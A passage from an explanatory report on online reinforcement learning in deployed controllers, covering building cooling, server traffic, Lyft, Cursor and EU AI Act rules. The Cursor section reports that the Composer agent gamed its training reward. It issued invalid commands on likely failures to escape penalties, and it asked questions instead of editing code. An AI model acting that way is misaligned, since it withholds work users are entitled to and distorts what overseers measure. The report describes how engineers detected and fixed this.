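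The dwell time should apply only to the baseline, because an operator can't wait 35 minutes to remove a learner policy that quadruples the error at every step. The baseline must then run long enough to offset growth under the learner as well. If the learner can be removed at any moment, the condition becomes C²·ρ^τ < 1, and the baseline's minimum dwell time rises to 14 steps.

### A combined design for server traffic

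Hamadanian and colleagues ran one of the early tests that combined fallback with change detection, renewed exploration and separate policies for different conditions. They simulated ten servers behind a proxy that sends each request to the server with the shortest queue. One request in ten takes ten times as long as it should. To avoid waiting for these slow requests, the proxy can *hedge* by sending a duplicate to another server if a request hasn't finished by a certain time, and using whichever result arrives first.

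Every half second, the learner chose a timeout from six values between 3 and 300 milliseconds, or turned hedging off. Its reward was the negative of the 95th-percentile latency, the time within which 95% of jobs finish. A short timeout speeds up more slow jobs but adds work for the servers. The best choice depends on how many requests arrive and how large they are. The experimenters took both from one day of 2018 records from a production web cluster.

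Exploration in this system can cause a runaway failure. Once the queues are long enough, every job takes more than 300 milliseconds, so even the longest timeout duplicates every job, which makes the queues longer. Only turning hedging off can drain the queues, but while the learner is still learning to do this, they grow beyond the range covered by its past data, which is then of little use. In some runs without protection, the queues grew to tens of thousands of jobs and the learner never recovered.

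If any queue exceeded 50 jobs, a safeguard took control and turned hedging off. It returned control when every queue was below 3 jobs. The wide gap between these thresholds kept the system from switching back and forth. Without the safeguard, latency during exploration could be ten times the worst latency with it.

To handle changes in traffic, the system also used a detector that sorted traffic into types by the arrival rate and size of jobs. The first time a type appeared, the learner explored and trained a policy for it. When that type returned, the system selected the same policy again, in effect rolling back to the version suited to current conditions. Choosing the wrong policy 10% of the time did not hurt performance.

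The experimenters tested the parts separately by switching among three types of traffic. A learner that explored only at the start failed on new types, while one that explored once for each type found a good policy for all three. When the traffic changed slowly, separate policies did much better than a single network, even one that could observe the type. When it changed a thousand times faster, a single network that observed the type did as well as separate policies, because each stretch of training contained a mixture of types.

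Training in advance was a poor substitute. *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It*, a shorter account of the same project by Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, reports that a policy trained on other traffic had a 95th-percentile latency 188% higher in one case and 38% higher in another than a policy trained for the right traffic.

Hamadanian and colleagues tested the full design on traffic that changed naturally. On a trace that changed slowly, the design did up to twice as well as a single policy trained with the same algorithm, A2C, and 22% better on average. It also did better on a trace with frequent, abrupt changes, where the single policy worked well in busy periods but not in quiet ones, because their small latencies contributed little to its training loss. All the methods compared had the safeguard, so the gains came from the detector and the separate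 policies, not from fallback.

The generic change detector in the comparison, by Alegre and colleagues, detects transitions that don't fit its learned models. With its default settings, it created hundreds of models. The experimenters raised its alarm threshold from the default range of 100–300 to 300,000 so that it would create about as many models as their own detector. It still failed to identify the types of traffic. The slow trace had no sudden changes to detect. On the abrupt trace, conditions didn't last long enough for the detector to learn them, and it started new models more or less at random.

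This comparison favours the experimenters' detector in two ways. They fitted it to the same trace they tested it on, so it used information about future traffic that a live system would not have. They also used the generic detector with a different learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, which may account for some of its poor results. The generic detector's failure to sort the traffic is therefore better evidence against generic detection than the difference in latency. The group's later method, LCPO, protects old behaviour within a single network, so it does not need to sort conditions into types.

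The design would be hard to copy in a slower plant. Learning a policy for one type of traffic took 728,000 decisions, or about four days at two decisions a second. A controller that acts every five minutes would need nearly seven years to make that many. The servers also have an unusually good baseline, because turning hedging off takes effect immediately and stops the duplicates that cause the runaway.

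The experimenters also tried the combined design on simulated video streaming, where the learner chooses the quality of each piece of video and the picture freezes if the buffer runs out. At first the learner had control only when the buffer was nearly full, and a standard rule handled the riskier moments when it was lower. The buffer level the learner needed for control then gradually fell to zero.

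A learner that acts only when the buffer is full gains no experience of an almost empty one. The experimenters therefore gave it false, lower buffer readings, so that it could practise for emergencies without putting the viewer at risk of a freeze. Initial training caused far less freezing than without the safeguard, and the final performance was just as good. This works because the buffer follows simple arithmetic, so the software can calculate what would have happened at the lower level. To do the same with a hot-water tank, engineers would need a model that correctly predicts how a colder tank would behave.

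## What has happened in real deployments?

Engineers have used learning controllers to run a few cooling systems, some houses and several large online services. Published accounts usually give the total saving. Far fewer separate the effect of learning after installation from the effect of installing a better controller.

### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators, who checked them and applied them by hand. The operators found this too laborious, so Google let a later version control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes this later version. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict energy use after each possible action. The software then ruled out actions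 that violated a set of safety constraints and chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use.

Google gave the system eight safeguards:

- Operators could override it at any time.
- The site's existing rules stood by as a backup.
- Software monitored the safety constraints continuously.
- A violation triggered an automatic switch to a neutral state.
- Handovers were smooth, to avoid sudden changes.
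- The cloud software checked each action against the constraints, and the local control system checked it again.
- The software discarded actions whose results it could not predict with confidence.
- The cloud and the site stayed in constant communication.

At launch, the system used 12% less energy per ton of cooling than a historical baseline. Nine months later, it used about 30% less. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to learning from more data, but they don't say how often Google updated the model.

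The weather is another possible explanation. Energy per ton accounts for how much cooling the servers need, but not for how easily the outside air can provide it. One operator praised the system for using winter conditions to make colder water, and savings from this would rise in winter even if the model were never updated. Running a copy of the launch model on alternate days would have separated the effect of the weather from the effect of updating the model.

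### The Trane buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account of a similar controller. The researchers worked with Trane, which supplies building management systems, and used the controller to run the chillers at two sites. One was a university, and the other combined shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

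Each day, this controller's software retrained its neural networks on data up to that day, and the updated policy then ran the plant. Ali and colleagues classify the controller as frozen with periodic retraining, but it is closer to online reinforcement learning because its policy changed daily using the results of its own actions.

Every five minutes, the controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It worked as follows:

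1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obey 59 constraints on the actions.
2. Use ten neural networks to predict power use over the next 15 minutes for each combination, along with the extreme values of 24 measurements that have limits.
3. Reject a combination if the average prediction for any of those measurements, plus the standard deviation of the ten predictions, exceeds an upper limit. Lower limits work the same way in reverse.
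4. Usually, pick the combination with the lowest predicted power use plus its standard deviation.
5. In 5% of decisions, explore by picking at random from the remaining combinations, favouring those with low predicted power use minus the standard deviation.

The ten networks had the same structure but started from different random weights, so their predictions tended to differ for actions that were rare in the data. Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F and the ten predictions average 44.5 °F. The action passes if their standard deviation is 0.3 °F and fails if it is 0.8 °F.

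Suppose one allowed action is predicted to use 500 kilowatts of power, with a standard deviation of 10, and another 490 kilowatts, with a standard deviation of 40. The normal rule adds the standard deviation to the prediction, which gives scores of 510 and 530, so the first action is chosen because its score is lower. The exploration rule subtracts the standard deviation, which gives 490 and 450 and favours the second action. About 14 of the 288 decisions in a day were exploratory, and these had to pass the same constraint checks as the others.

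The building management system also checked every action and could change it. It took back control if the learner broke a constraint by more than the permitted amount or produced no action, much as in the Simplex architecture. Staff on either side could switch the learner off, but only a person at Trane could switch it back on.

Each trial lasted three months, and the learner and Trane's existing controller ran on alternate days. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learner used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept within the limits about as often as the existing controller. Trane had tuned that controller before the trials, so it was a stronger baseline than the controller at an average chiller plant.

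If daily energy use varies by 10% after correcting for weather, 45 days on each controller are enough to detect a difference of about 6%, so the savings were probably real. It is much less clear whether the daily updates contributed to them.

Savings grew during the trials, and Luo and colleagues suggest three reasons: more training data, software fixes and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. Their breakdown of data from July to November supports the weather explanation, since the learner saved most when the air was cool and the load was low. They did not test a version that had stopped learning, because comparing two learned policies would have taken longer than the trials allowed.

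### What went wrong at the Trane sites

Early versions of the networks made predictions that did not depend on the controller's actions. The existing controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings hardly varied in the historical records. A network could predict energy use with low error from the weather and the load alone, but it was then useless for choosing actions. The same lack of excitation, meaning too little variation in the control inputs to learn their effects, caused problems for earlier adaptive controllers.

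Luo and colleagues found the problem by testing whether the predictions responded correctly to changes in the settings. In the records, for example, two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons and less at 800 tons. The engineers built a few dozen such relationships into automatic tests and used the combined score as the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. They also removed misleading inputs, sometimes accepting a larger prediction error to get a model that responded properly to actions.

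Even then, the networks failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The engineers decided to train only on data the learner had generated, although the existing controller had produced about ten times as much. Their decision is strong practical support for exploration, but the trials were too short to measure how much each fix helped.

The plant also changed. Chillers lose capacity over months or years as their heat exchangers foul, and regain it at once when cleaned. Temperature sensors drifted, and a recalibration made their readings jump. Several times, engineers changed the software that turned the learner's actions into equipment commands, so the same action could have a different effect the next day.

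The learner adapted to a sensor error in a way that could have caused problems once the error was fixed. A chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the main supply thermometer, whose upper limit was 45 °F. This difference let the learner set the chiller to 47 °F and still meet the limit. If a technician had corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would have produced water 2 °F over the limit. After 60 days of data, the first day with the corrected sensor would have made up less than 2% of the training set, so the learner might have been slow to adjust. If the main thermometer was the faulty one, the water was already too warm before any correction.

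Conflicting constraints sometimes left the learner with no permitted action, and the engineers had to work out with Trane which constraints to relax. The learner looked only 15 minutes ahead, but chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so hand-written rules decided how many to run. The engineers also dealt with stuck sensors, missing data and mismatched units. The system therefore changed during each trial for many reasons besides learning.

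### A month in an occupied house

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning controller in a house in Indiana. It adjusted a heat pump's thermostat once an hour for a month in early 2025. The team knew of only four earlier peer-reviewed studies in homes, with 43 days of testing in total, and three of them had trained their policies in simulators.

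The learner started by imitating the existing controller. It then updated its model of the house and the weights in its planning objective every two hours on the first day and daily after that. A fixed rule prevented it from setting the thermostat below 17 °C.

The comparison included a predictive controller whose model of the house stayed fixed:

| | Existing control | Fixed model | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
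| Energy saved, corrected for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, corrected for indoor temperature too | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

Much of the learner's saving came from keeping the house cooler. Its savings did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from the fixed model's with either correction. The learner's 95% confidence interval for the first figure was wide, from 2.6% to 38.4%, partly because the analysis had only 23 usable days for the learner. Data for the other two controllers came from the winter of 2022–23, so changes in the house or its occupants could also have affected the results.

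The occupants reported discomfort three times. The first report came on the second day, when the house had become cold, and the learner quickly put more weight on temperature. The other two came when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that time. More learning would not have prevented these two reports, because the target was wrong.

Some of the learner's estimates became physically impossible. Its estimate of the heat gained from the sun started near zero and turned negative, so in the model, sunshine cooled the house. Most of the estimates were still changing when the trial ended.

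Mulayim and colleagues suggest two causes for the bad estimates. The learner never explored deliberately, so its data contained little variation. It also planned how much power to use but could only send a temperature to the thermostat, which had its own sensor in another place. The actual power was sometimes very different from the plan, which added errors to the training data. The controller still saved energy, so someone watching only the energy bill would have missed the bad estimates.

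Communication and measurement failures interrupted the trial five times, for about seven days in all. Such faults are more dangerous for a learner than for a fixed controller, because if a command never reaches the thermostat but the software records it as carried out, the learner trains on false data. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data.

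### The hotels so far

The hotel controller has not yet operated any valves, but a shadow trial that began in September 2026 has already exposed problems. Ali and colleagues found that it recommended abrupt swings between extremes for fan-coil units, a type of equipment it had not trained on. The fans in these units were off 23% of the time, although the earlier records had shown them always on. A faulty energy meter also made it impossible to calculate savings.

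They also tested the nightly learning on 60 days of recorded data. With the original learning rule, the policy's valve positions drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from the active controller's. This is some of the most direct evidence that updates from real building data can go badly wrong, and the replay revealed it without making any guests uncomfortable. The version of the rule now on trial penalizes moving away from the deployed policy's actions.

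Learning to predict has caused fewer problems. A separate network in the same system forecasts temperatures and updates itself every five minutes. Over an 18-month replay, its average error was between 0.16 and 0.45 °C, depending on the type of unit, and its daily errors did not trend upward over the final 25 days.

### Predictions at a water-treatment plant

Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) compared a learner that kept updating with one that stopped. They used data from a Canadian drinking-water plant, where 480 sensor values arrive every second. The learners made predictions but did not control the plant.

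Each learner estimated a value function with a sensor's readings in place of the reward. At each step, it moved its current estimate toward the sum of the next reading and the discount factor γ times its next estimate. With one reading a second and γ = 0.99, the estimate covers about the next 100 seconds.

Conditions at the plant change in many ways. In spring, melting snow makes the river water cloudier. Cleaning a dirty sensor changes the pattern of its readings. Several times a day the plant reverses the flow to wash its filters, and some sensors then have a different normal range.

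Janjua and colleagues found that updating online could significantly improve predictions compared with training only on past records. This supports continued learning in a changing plant, but prediction is easier than control. The learner's predictions did not affect the water or the readings it received, whereas a control policy determines what data the learner sees next, and a bad one can damage the plant.

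A controller would also have much less experience to learn from than the volume of data suggests. Operators typically change the chemical dose no more than once a day, so a year contains over 31 million sets of readings but at most about 365 dosing decisions. Some effects of those decisions, such as filter damage, take months to appear.

### Famous cases that did not learn in the field

Several well-known successes used frozen policies, including the balloon and tokamak controllers mentioned earlier and a curling robot that Janjua and colleagues cite. These cases show that learned policies can work on real equipment, but they are not evidence about continued learning.

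*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes how Meta used reinforcement learning to tune software that bids for advertising space. Meta did all the learning offline because a poorly trained bidding policy could have lost millions of dollars within hours. For two weeks, it added small random changes to the existing software's bids on a fraction of its traffic, which lowered performance by about half a percent. It then trained on the records of those bids and installed only the improved settings.

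Facebook's system for deciding whether to send notifications retrained daily on data that included the results of its own decisions. In live comparisons, it started out no better than the system it replaced and then improved, which suggests that learning after release helped. However, the gain may have come from training on its own records instead of the old system's, rather than from adapting to changes in users' behaviour.

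### Lyft's driver matching

Companies that run online services can collect far more data than a building can, and some have published clearer records of their updates. The ride-hailing company Lyft uses online learning to match drivers with riders. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain that the system estimates how much a driver can expect to earn in the next few hours from each place and time. After each round of matching, it updates the value V of a matched driver's current position s, without waiting for the trip to take place:

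V(s) ← V(s) + α·[r + γ^d·V(s′) − V(s)]

where r is the fare, d is the length of the trip, s′ is the destination and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose the driver's current position is worth $225, the fare is $45 and the destination is worth $200. Ignoring the discount, the trip is worth $20 more than expected. With α = 0.1, the value of the current position rises by $2. Every few seconds, Lyft chooses the set of matches with the greatest total gain. It avoided deep neural networks here because it considered them too hard to inspect.

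Lyft tested the system for a month by repeatedly switching it on and off in each region. It could not give half its users the new system, because both groups would have shared drivers. The market took two to three hours to settle after the learner took over, so each period had to be longer than four hours to show the full effect.

Lyft's new matching system reduced the number of requests with no available driver by 13%, and Lyft estimated that the system would bring in over $30 million a year. An early version had made poor matches in a significant number of cases because it left out some details of how the market works.

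This is good evidence for the system as a whole. But the comparison was with a matching method that did not estimate drivers' future earnings, so it doesn't show how much worse the same system would have been with weekly updates.

### Cursor's code completion and coding agent

Cursor makes software that helps people write code. Its Tab feature suggests the next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update take 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified form of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing scores zero. The best policy then shows a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

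The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was that users saw fewer unwanted suggestions.

Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, an agent that can edit files and run commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe releasing a new version as often as every five hours, after testing it for serious regressions. They also report two failures.

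The training software originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. The engineers changed the reward after monitoring showed the share of edits falling.

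A plant controller could likewise learn to exploit records that its training software leaves out.

### Fallbacks in a clinical trial

The Oralytics trial used online learning to decide when to send people reminders and encouragement to brush their teeth. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes its safeguards. The main trial had 70 participants, each for 70 days. The algorithm made two decisions a day for each person and updated its policy every Sunday using everyone's data.

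If the software could not choose an action normally, it sent each message with 50% probability, or about one message a day. It also prepared a schedule for all 70 days in advance, so a later breakdown would not leave participants without messages. The software stored malformed or late data but did not learn from them. Staff checked every day that nobody was receiving too many or too few messages.

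Trella and colleagues also recommend saving every version of the policy, the data used for each update and the probability of each action. Researchers can use these records to reconstruct what the learner did and estimate how other policies would have performed. A building operator could keep the same records but would need a different fallback, because switching a chiller at random could damage it, whereas sending a message at random is harmless.

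### How strong is the evidence?

The building trials were too short to test the main argument for continued learning. If a chiller takes two years to foul, a three-month trial covers an eighth of that time. The Indiana trial covered part of one winter. None of these trials shows how a learner performs after several years of wear, repairs and changes in use.

In most cases, the people who built the system also measured its performance. The Trane trials are partly protected against bias because Trane supplied the existing controller and its employees helped write the paper, so they had a reason to want a fair comparison. The Google and Cursor accounts are company blog posts that give much less detail about methods.

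Failures are probably underreported. A company has little reason to publish a trial it stopped after a week, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds that few of the field applications it covers are adequately documented. Even among published successes, neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues report how often control returned to the existing system, although both describe ways for that to happen.

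The accounts of the Google, Trane and Indiana systems describe no lasting collapse like that of the simulated ant. But the Trane sites provide only two trials, and two successes out of two are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 78%. The successes also depended on engineers who watched closely and fixed problems as they arose, and an ordinary building might not have such engineers.

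None of the trials in which a learner controlled a building compared it with a frozen copy of itself. The difference between two versions of a policy may be small, so detecting it would take more data than those trials collected. If daily energy use varies by 10%, detecting a 2% benefit from updating would take about 390 days on each version. A company with 13 similar buildings could run the test in two months by alternating the current policy with a copy saved a year earlier.

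## Should a deployed controller keep learning at all?

No field trial has shown whether a plant does better with a controller that keeps learning or with a frozen copy of that controller. The choice therefore depends on arguments, simulations and, for some plants, the law.

### The case for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues argue for continued learning in what they call *measurable deployment*, where a system still receives a trustworthy reward after installation, but its surroundings are too complicated for it to find an optimal policy with the memory, computing power and data it has. They accept that some other systems can stop learning, such as a checkers program that has solved the game.

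Their argument starts from Abel and colleagues' definition, under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents for it never stop learning. In measurable deployment, no policy within reach is best in every situation. Whichever policy the controller settles on, another will eventually do better. The reward helps the controller find that better policy, so the best agent keeps learning.

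In the one-line plant, no single gain suits both the worn and the repaired actuator, so a controller that can store only one gain has to keep changing it. A controller that stored two gains and had a wear sensor could stop learning. So whether a plant needs continual learning depends partly on the controller.

Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change after deployment:

- The system's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommendation system shifts its users' tastes.
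- The surroundings change for outside reasons, such as seasons, ageing hardware or new market conditions.
- The goals change because regulations, safety limits or the owner's priorities do.
- Situations arise that training never covered, including rare disasters that a learner may wrongly treat as impossible.

Not every change in conditions requires learning on the live plant. If only the goal changes, engineers can recalculate the rewards in the old records and retrain offline. A frozen policy can handle seasons if it receives weather data and its training covered the whole year. A controller can learn from a rare disaster only after surviving it. The case for learning on the live plant is strongest when the plant changes in hidden ways, such as through wear, especially if the controller's own actions cause those changes.

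The definition also describes only the best possible agent. Even if that agent never stops learning, an available algorithm may not beat its own frozen copy. The simulated ant that collapsed under constant friction would have done better if it had stopped learning. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge problems such as forgetting and loss of plasticity, but treat them as faults of particular algorithms rather than reasons to doubt that continual learning is needed. An operator has to choose among existing algorithms, so those faults still count against leaving learning on.

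### The rusting pendulum

Behdin and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simulated rod that hangs from a hinge. The controller has to swing it upright and keep it there while the hinge rusts. At each moment, the rod's rotation speed ω changes at the rate

(3g/2l)·y + (3/ml²)·A − b·ω

where g is gravity, l and m are the rod's length and mass, y is the sine of its angle from upright, and A is the torque the controller applies. The last term is the rust. Its coefficient b grows roughly with the square of time, with some random noise. If a one-metre, one-kilogram rod turns at 3 radians per second and b is 0.5, cancelling the drag takes an extra torque of 0.5 newton-metres.

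The learner used Sarsa(λ), a method that adjusts its estimates of action values at every step, and chose among seven levels of torque. It ran for 250,000 steps without a reset, which would take almost two and a half years for a controller that acts every five minutes. The experimenters compared it with copies of its policy, saved every 30,000 steps and run without updates. They repeated the experiment 30 times.

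On an ordinary pendulum, the frozen policy did as well as the learner once learning had settled. On the rusting one, the frozen policy got worse because it had not learned to apply enough torque, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. Behdin and colleagues plot these results but don't quantify the gap, which they say tuning the learning rate might reduce.

The experiment shows that a learner can follow steady wear, but it leaves out most of what makes learning risky. The hinge rusts but is never oiled, so the experiment doesn't test what happens after a repair. In the one-line plant, the learner also did well while the actuator wore out, and it became dangerous only after the repair. The pendulum's reward is always correct, and a fall causes no damage. The pendulum learner also estimated values with a linear formula over fixed features, so the experiment provides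 little evidence about how deep networks fail.

### Replies to the critics

One objection is that periodic retraining already lets deployed systems adapt. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining can count as continual learning if the system itself decides when to retrain. They oppose leaving that decision to people, because the policy then improves only when someone notices a problem. By this standard, a controller that starts learning after an automatic alarm is a continual learner, even if its policy is frozen for most of the year.

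Critics also say that policies trained in a wide enough range of simulations can cope with any conditions they meet. Others reply that such training gives the controller a good start but covers only the conditions that someone simulated. Hamadanian and colleagues' wind experiments fit both views, since the policies trained in advance usually did better but had been trained on every wind pattern in the test.

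Behdin and colleagues concede more about rewards, which can be scarce or unreliable after deployment. Engineers can test a robot vacuum cleaner thoroughly in a factory, but it gets only sporadic feedback in a home. Rewards may also arrive late, and a worn sensor can corrupt them. Behdin and colleagues therefore limit their position to cases where the reward exists and can be trusted, such as clicks, revenue and accepted suggestions. In a plant, the reward often comes from sensors that age with the rest of the equipment, so many plants may meet this condition only when their sensors are in good order.

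On safety, they answer that a frozen policy either degrades or needs people to intervene, and that both are risky. This is a fair criticism of a policy that nobody maintains, but it doesn't show that a learner would be safer. They recommend continuous monitoring, a fallback policy, and treating saved versions of the policy as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". Operators who took this last recommendation literally would find it hard to roll back a bad update or work out which update caused an accident.

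### The case for frozen policies

Engineers can test a frozen policy for as long as they like before installing it, list the ways it fails, and know that it will not change afterward. Testing every combination of inputs is practical only if each input is reduced to very few levels. At a million combinations a second, a computer could check the hotel policy's responses in about three hours with three levels per input, but would need 15 years with five. Such a test would also show only what the policy commands, not how the building responds.

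A stronger argument for freezing is that a fixed policy accumulates evidence of its reliability in service. Suppose all 104 hotel units run one policy and none of them fails. After 29 days, the operator has about 3,000 unit-days of evidence, enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 per unit per day. If the policy changes every night, each version runs for only 104 unit-days, and at the same confidence level its daily failure rate could be as high as 2.8% per unit. These figures assume independent failures, so the real evidence is weaker in both cases, but the frozen policy still has more of it.

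Evidence from earlier versions of the controller still has some value if each update is small. But a small change can have a large effect near a stability limit, so the operator needs an argument for why the old evidence still applies. The usual algorithms don't provide one, and even the overview of learning-based control by Schoellig and colleagues focuses on methods that finish learning before the controller is deployed.

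However, the plant can still change after the policy is frozen. A year of safe operation with a clean heat exchanger is weak evidence that the same policy will be safe with a fouled one. A frozen policy therefore needs scheduled retests, and the operator has to pay for them even when the software has not changed.

### Learning only after an alarm

One compromise is to keep the policy frozen until monitoring detects a problem, as in the simulated heating network, where learning began only after three days of abnormal readings. A controller that learns every night updates its policy 365 times a year. If it learned nightly only for a week after each alarm, and there were three alarms a year, it would make 21 updates.

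An alarm does not protect the plant from the first effects of a change. If the learner in the one-line plant had adapted to the worn actuator and then frozen its gain at 5, the control loop would still be unstable immediately after the repair. The frozen controller would need a safety filter or a fallback, just as a continuous learner would.

A faulty thermometer could also trigger the alarm, so operators should check the sensors before learning begins. With slow wear, performance can decline for months before it crosses the threshold and triggers the alarm.

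### A frozen policy with a bounded adaptive controller

Another compromise is to freeze the large neural network and let a much simpler controller adapt. Saxena, Fierro and Scheinker (2026), in *Planning for Change*, tested this on a simulated robot arm that pushes a block or picks it up and carries it. A neural-network policy moves the arm to the block. Once the arm touches or grasps the block, *bounded extremum seeking* takes over.

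Extremum seeking finds a better action by constantly wiggling the command and watching the cost. In continuous form, the command in each direction is

u = √(α·ω)·cos(ω·t + c·D)

where D is the measured distance from the block to its goal, α and ω set the size and speed of the wiggle, and c sets how strongly it responds to D. When the arm moves the block toward the goal, D falls and the angle inside the cosine advances more slowly, so the arm spends longer moving that way. When D rises, the angle advances faster and the arm soon turns back. On average, the block moves toward the goal, although the controller has no model of the friction. The command can never exceed √(α·ω), whatever the measurements are.

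Saxena and colleagues trained a policy to push a block on a table with a friction coefficient of 1.0, then tested it on a table with patches of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The frozen policy alone lost contact with the block in the roughest patch. Extremum seeking alone could not find a useful initial pushing direction and drove the block off the table. Combining the two brought the block to the goal. The combination also followed a goal moving in a circle, where the frozen policy failed almost immediately, and was better than the frozen policy at carrying a block after a goal moving in three dimensions.

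They also proved that, if the wiggle is fast enough, the block gets close to the goal within a time of at most

D₀ / (c·α/2 − M − v)

where D₀ is the distance at handover, M is the largest effect friction can have on the block's motion, and v is the goal's top speed. If the block starts 0.3 metres away, c·α/2 is 0.10 metres per second, M is 0.03 and v is 0.02, the limit is six seconds. If friction gets worse and M reaches 0.08, the denominator is zero and the guarantee disappears. A faster wiggle makes the average motion more predictable but requires larger commands, since quadrupling ω doubles their maximum size.

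The evidence comes from example runs in a simulator, without success rates over many trials. The system also switches only once, so if the arm loses the block after the handover, the neural network can't take over again to recover it. Saxena and colleagues leave switching back to future work. A building would need much slower wiggles than a robot arm, because the controller has to wait for the rooms to respond before it can measure whether a command helped.

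Here "bounded" refers to the size of the commands. Designers can instead limit how far an adaptive part may move the controller from its tested settings. In the one-line plant, suppose the frozen gain is 1 and the adaptive part can change it by at most 0.8. The table gives each controller's total reward from an error of 8, first with the worn actuator, after the controller has adapted as far as its limits allow, and then after the repair, with that same gain.

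| Controller | Worn, b = 0.2 | Just after repair, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, k = 1 | −178 | −64 |
| Limited adaptation, k = 1.8 | −108 | −178 |
| Unlimited adaptation, k = 5 | −64 | loss without limit |

Limited adaptation recovers about 60% of the performance that the frozen controller loses to wear. After the repair, the adapting controller performs badly until it readjusts, but it stays stable. This works because someone knew that a gain of 1.8 would be safe on the repaired plant, whereas nobody knows which weights would be safe in a large network.

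### What decides between them

The speed of change limits how much a controller can gain from live learning. Suppose wear adds 6% a year to a plant's energy use at a steady rate, and retraining removes the whole increase. With one retraining a year, the average excess is 3%, or $3,000 a year on a $100,000 energy bill. With monthly retraining, it is 0.25%, or $250 a year, which is the most that even a perfect live learner could then save. By contrast, a walking robot that breaks a leg may fall long before anyone can retrain it.

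The gain then has to cover the cost of mistakes. If one bad update at this plant wastes $5,000, an otherwise perfect live learner breaks even with yearly retraining at one bad update every 20 months, and with monthly retraining at one every 20 years. Where a mistake could injure someone, the test should instead be whether a filter or fallback can prevent the injury whatever the learner does. A bad suggestion from Cursor's code completion usually distracts its user only briefly, so Cursor's success, like Lyft's, is weak support for live learning in a chemical plant.

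A learner that updates more often also responds sooner to an incorrect reward. Operators can ask whether they would notice if the main sensor drifted by a degree. If an independent meter would reveal the error within days, they can delay each update by that long. If nothing would reveal it, more learning may only move the policy further from what they want.

A good baseline controller makes learning safer but leaves less to gain from it. If the baseline is already within 2% of the best possible performance, the learner can add at most 2%, and the operator may reasonably decide that learning isn't worthwhile. If the baseline is poor but can still keep the plant within its limits, there is more to gain, and the operator can safely return control to the baseline if learning goes wrong. The hardest case is a plant that has changed so much that neither the baseline nor the frozen policy can control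 it. Keeping the policy frozen then gives no protection, and the operator must choose between adapting and shutting down.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, allows systems to keep learning in service but puts extra duties on those it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15(4), developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. Such a loop could arise if a policy stops using a faulty pump and so never gets data showing that the pump has been repaired. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

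Article 43(4), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes made by a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered those changes.

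This rule suits limited adaptation. In the one-line plant, a provider could declare that the gain will always stay between 0.2 and 1.8, and show that the loop is stable across that range for any actuator strength from 0.2 to 1.1. Declaring in advance what 100,000 network weights will become is much harder. An undeclared update does not automatically require a new assessment, because the recital covers changes that may affect compliance, but the provider loses the protection given to changes declared in advance.

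The dates changed in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 15:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and pressure equipment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

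The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 15(4) and 43(4). It also did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but that article has little practical effect until the classification rules and requirements apply.

Many building controllers will probably fall outside the high-risk class. Under the amendment, a system used only for performance optimisation, convenience or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A learner that lowers a hotel's cooling bill is therefore likely to be exempt, but not if its mistakes could burst a boiler. An independent safety system that makes the learner's failures harmless could therefore affect the learner's legal status.

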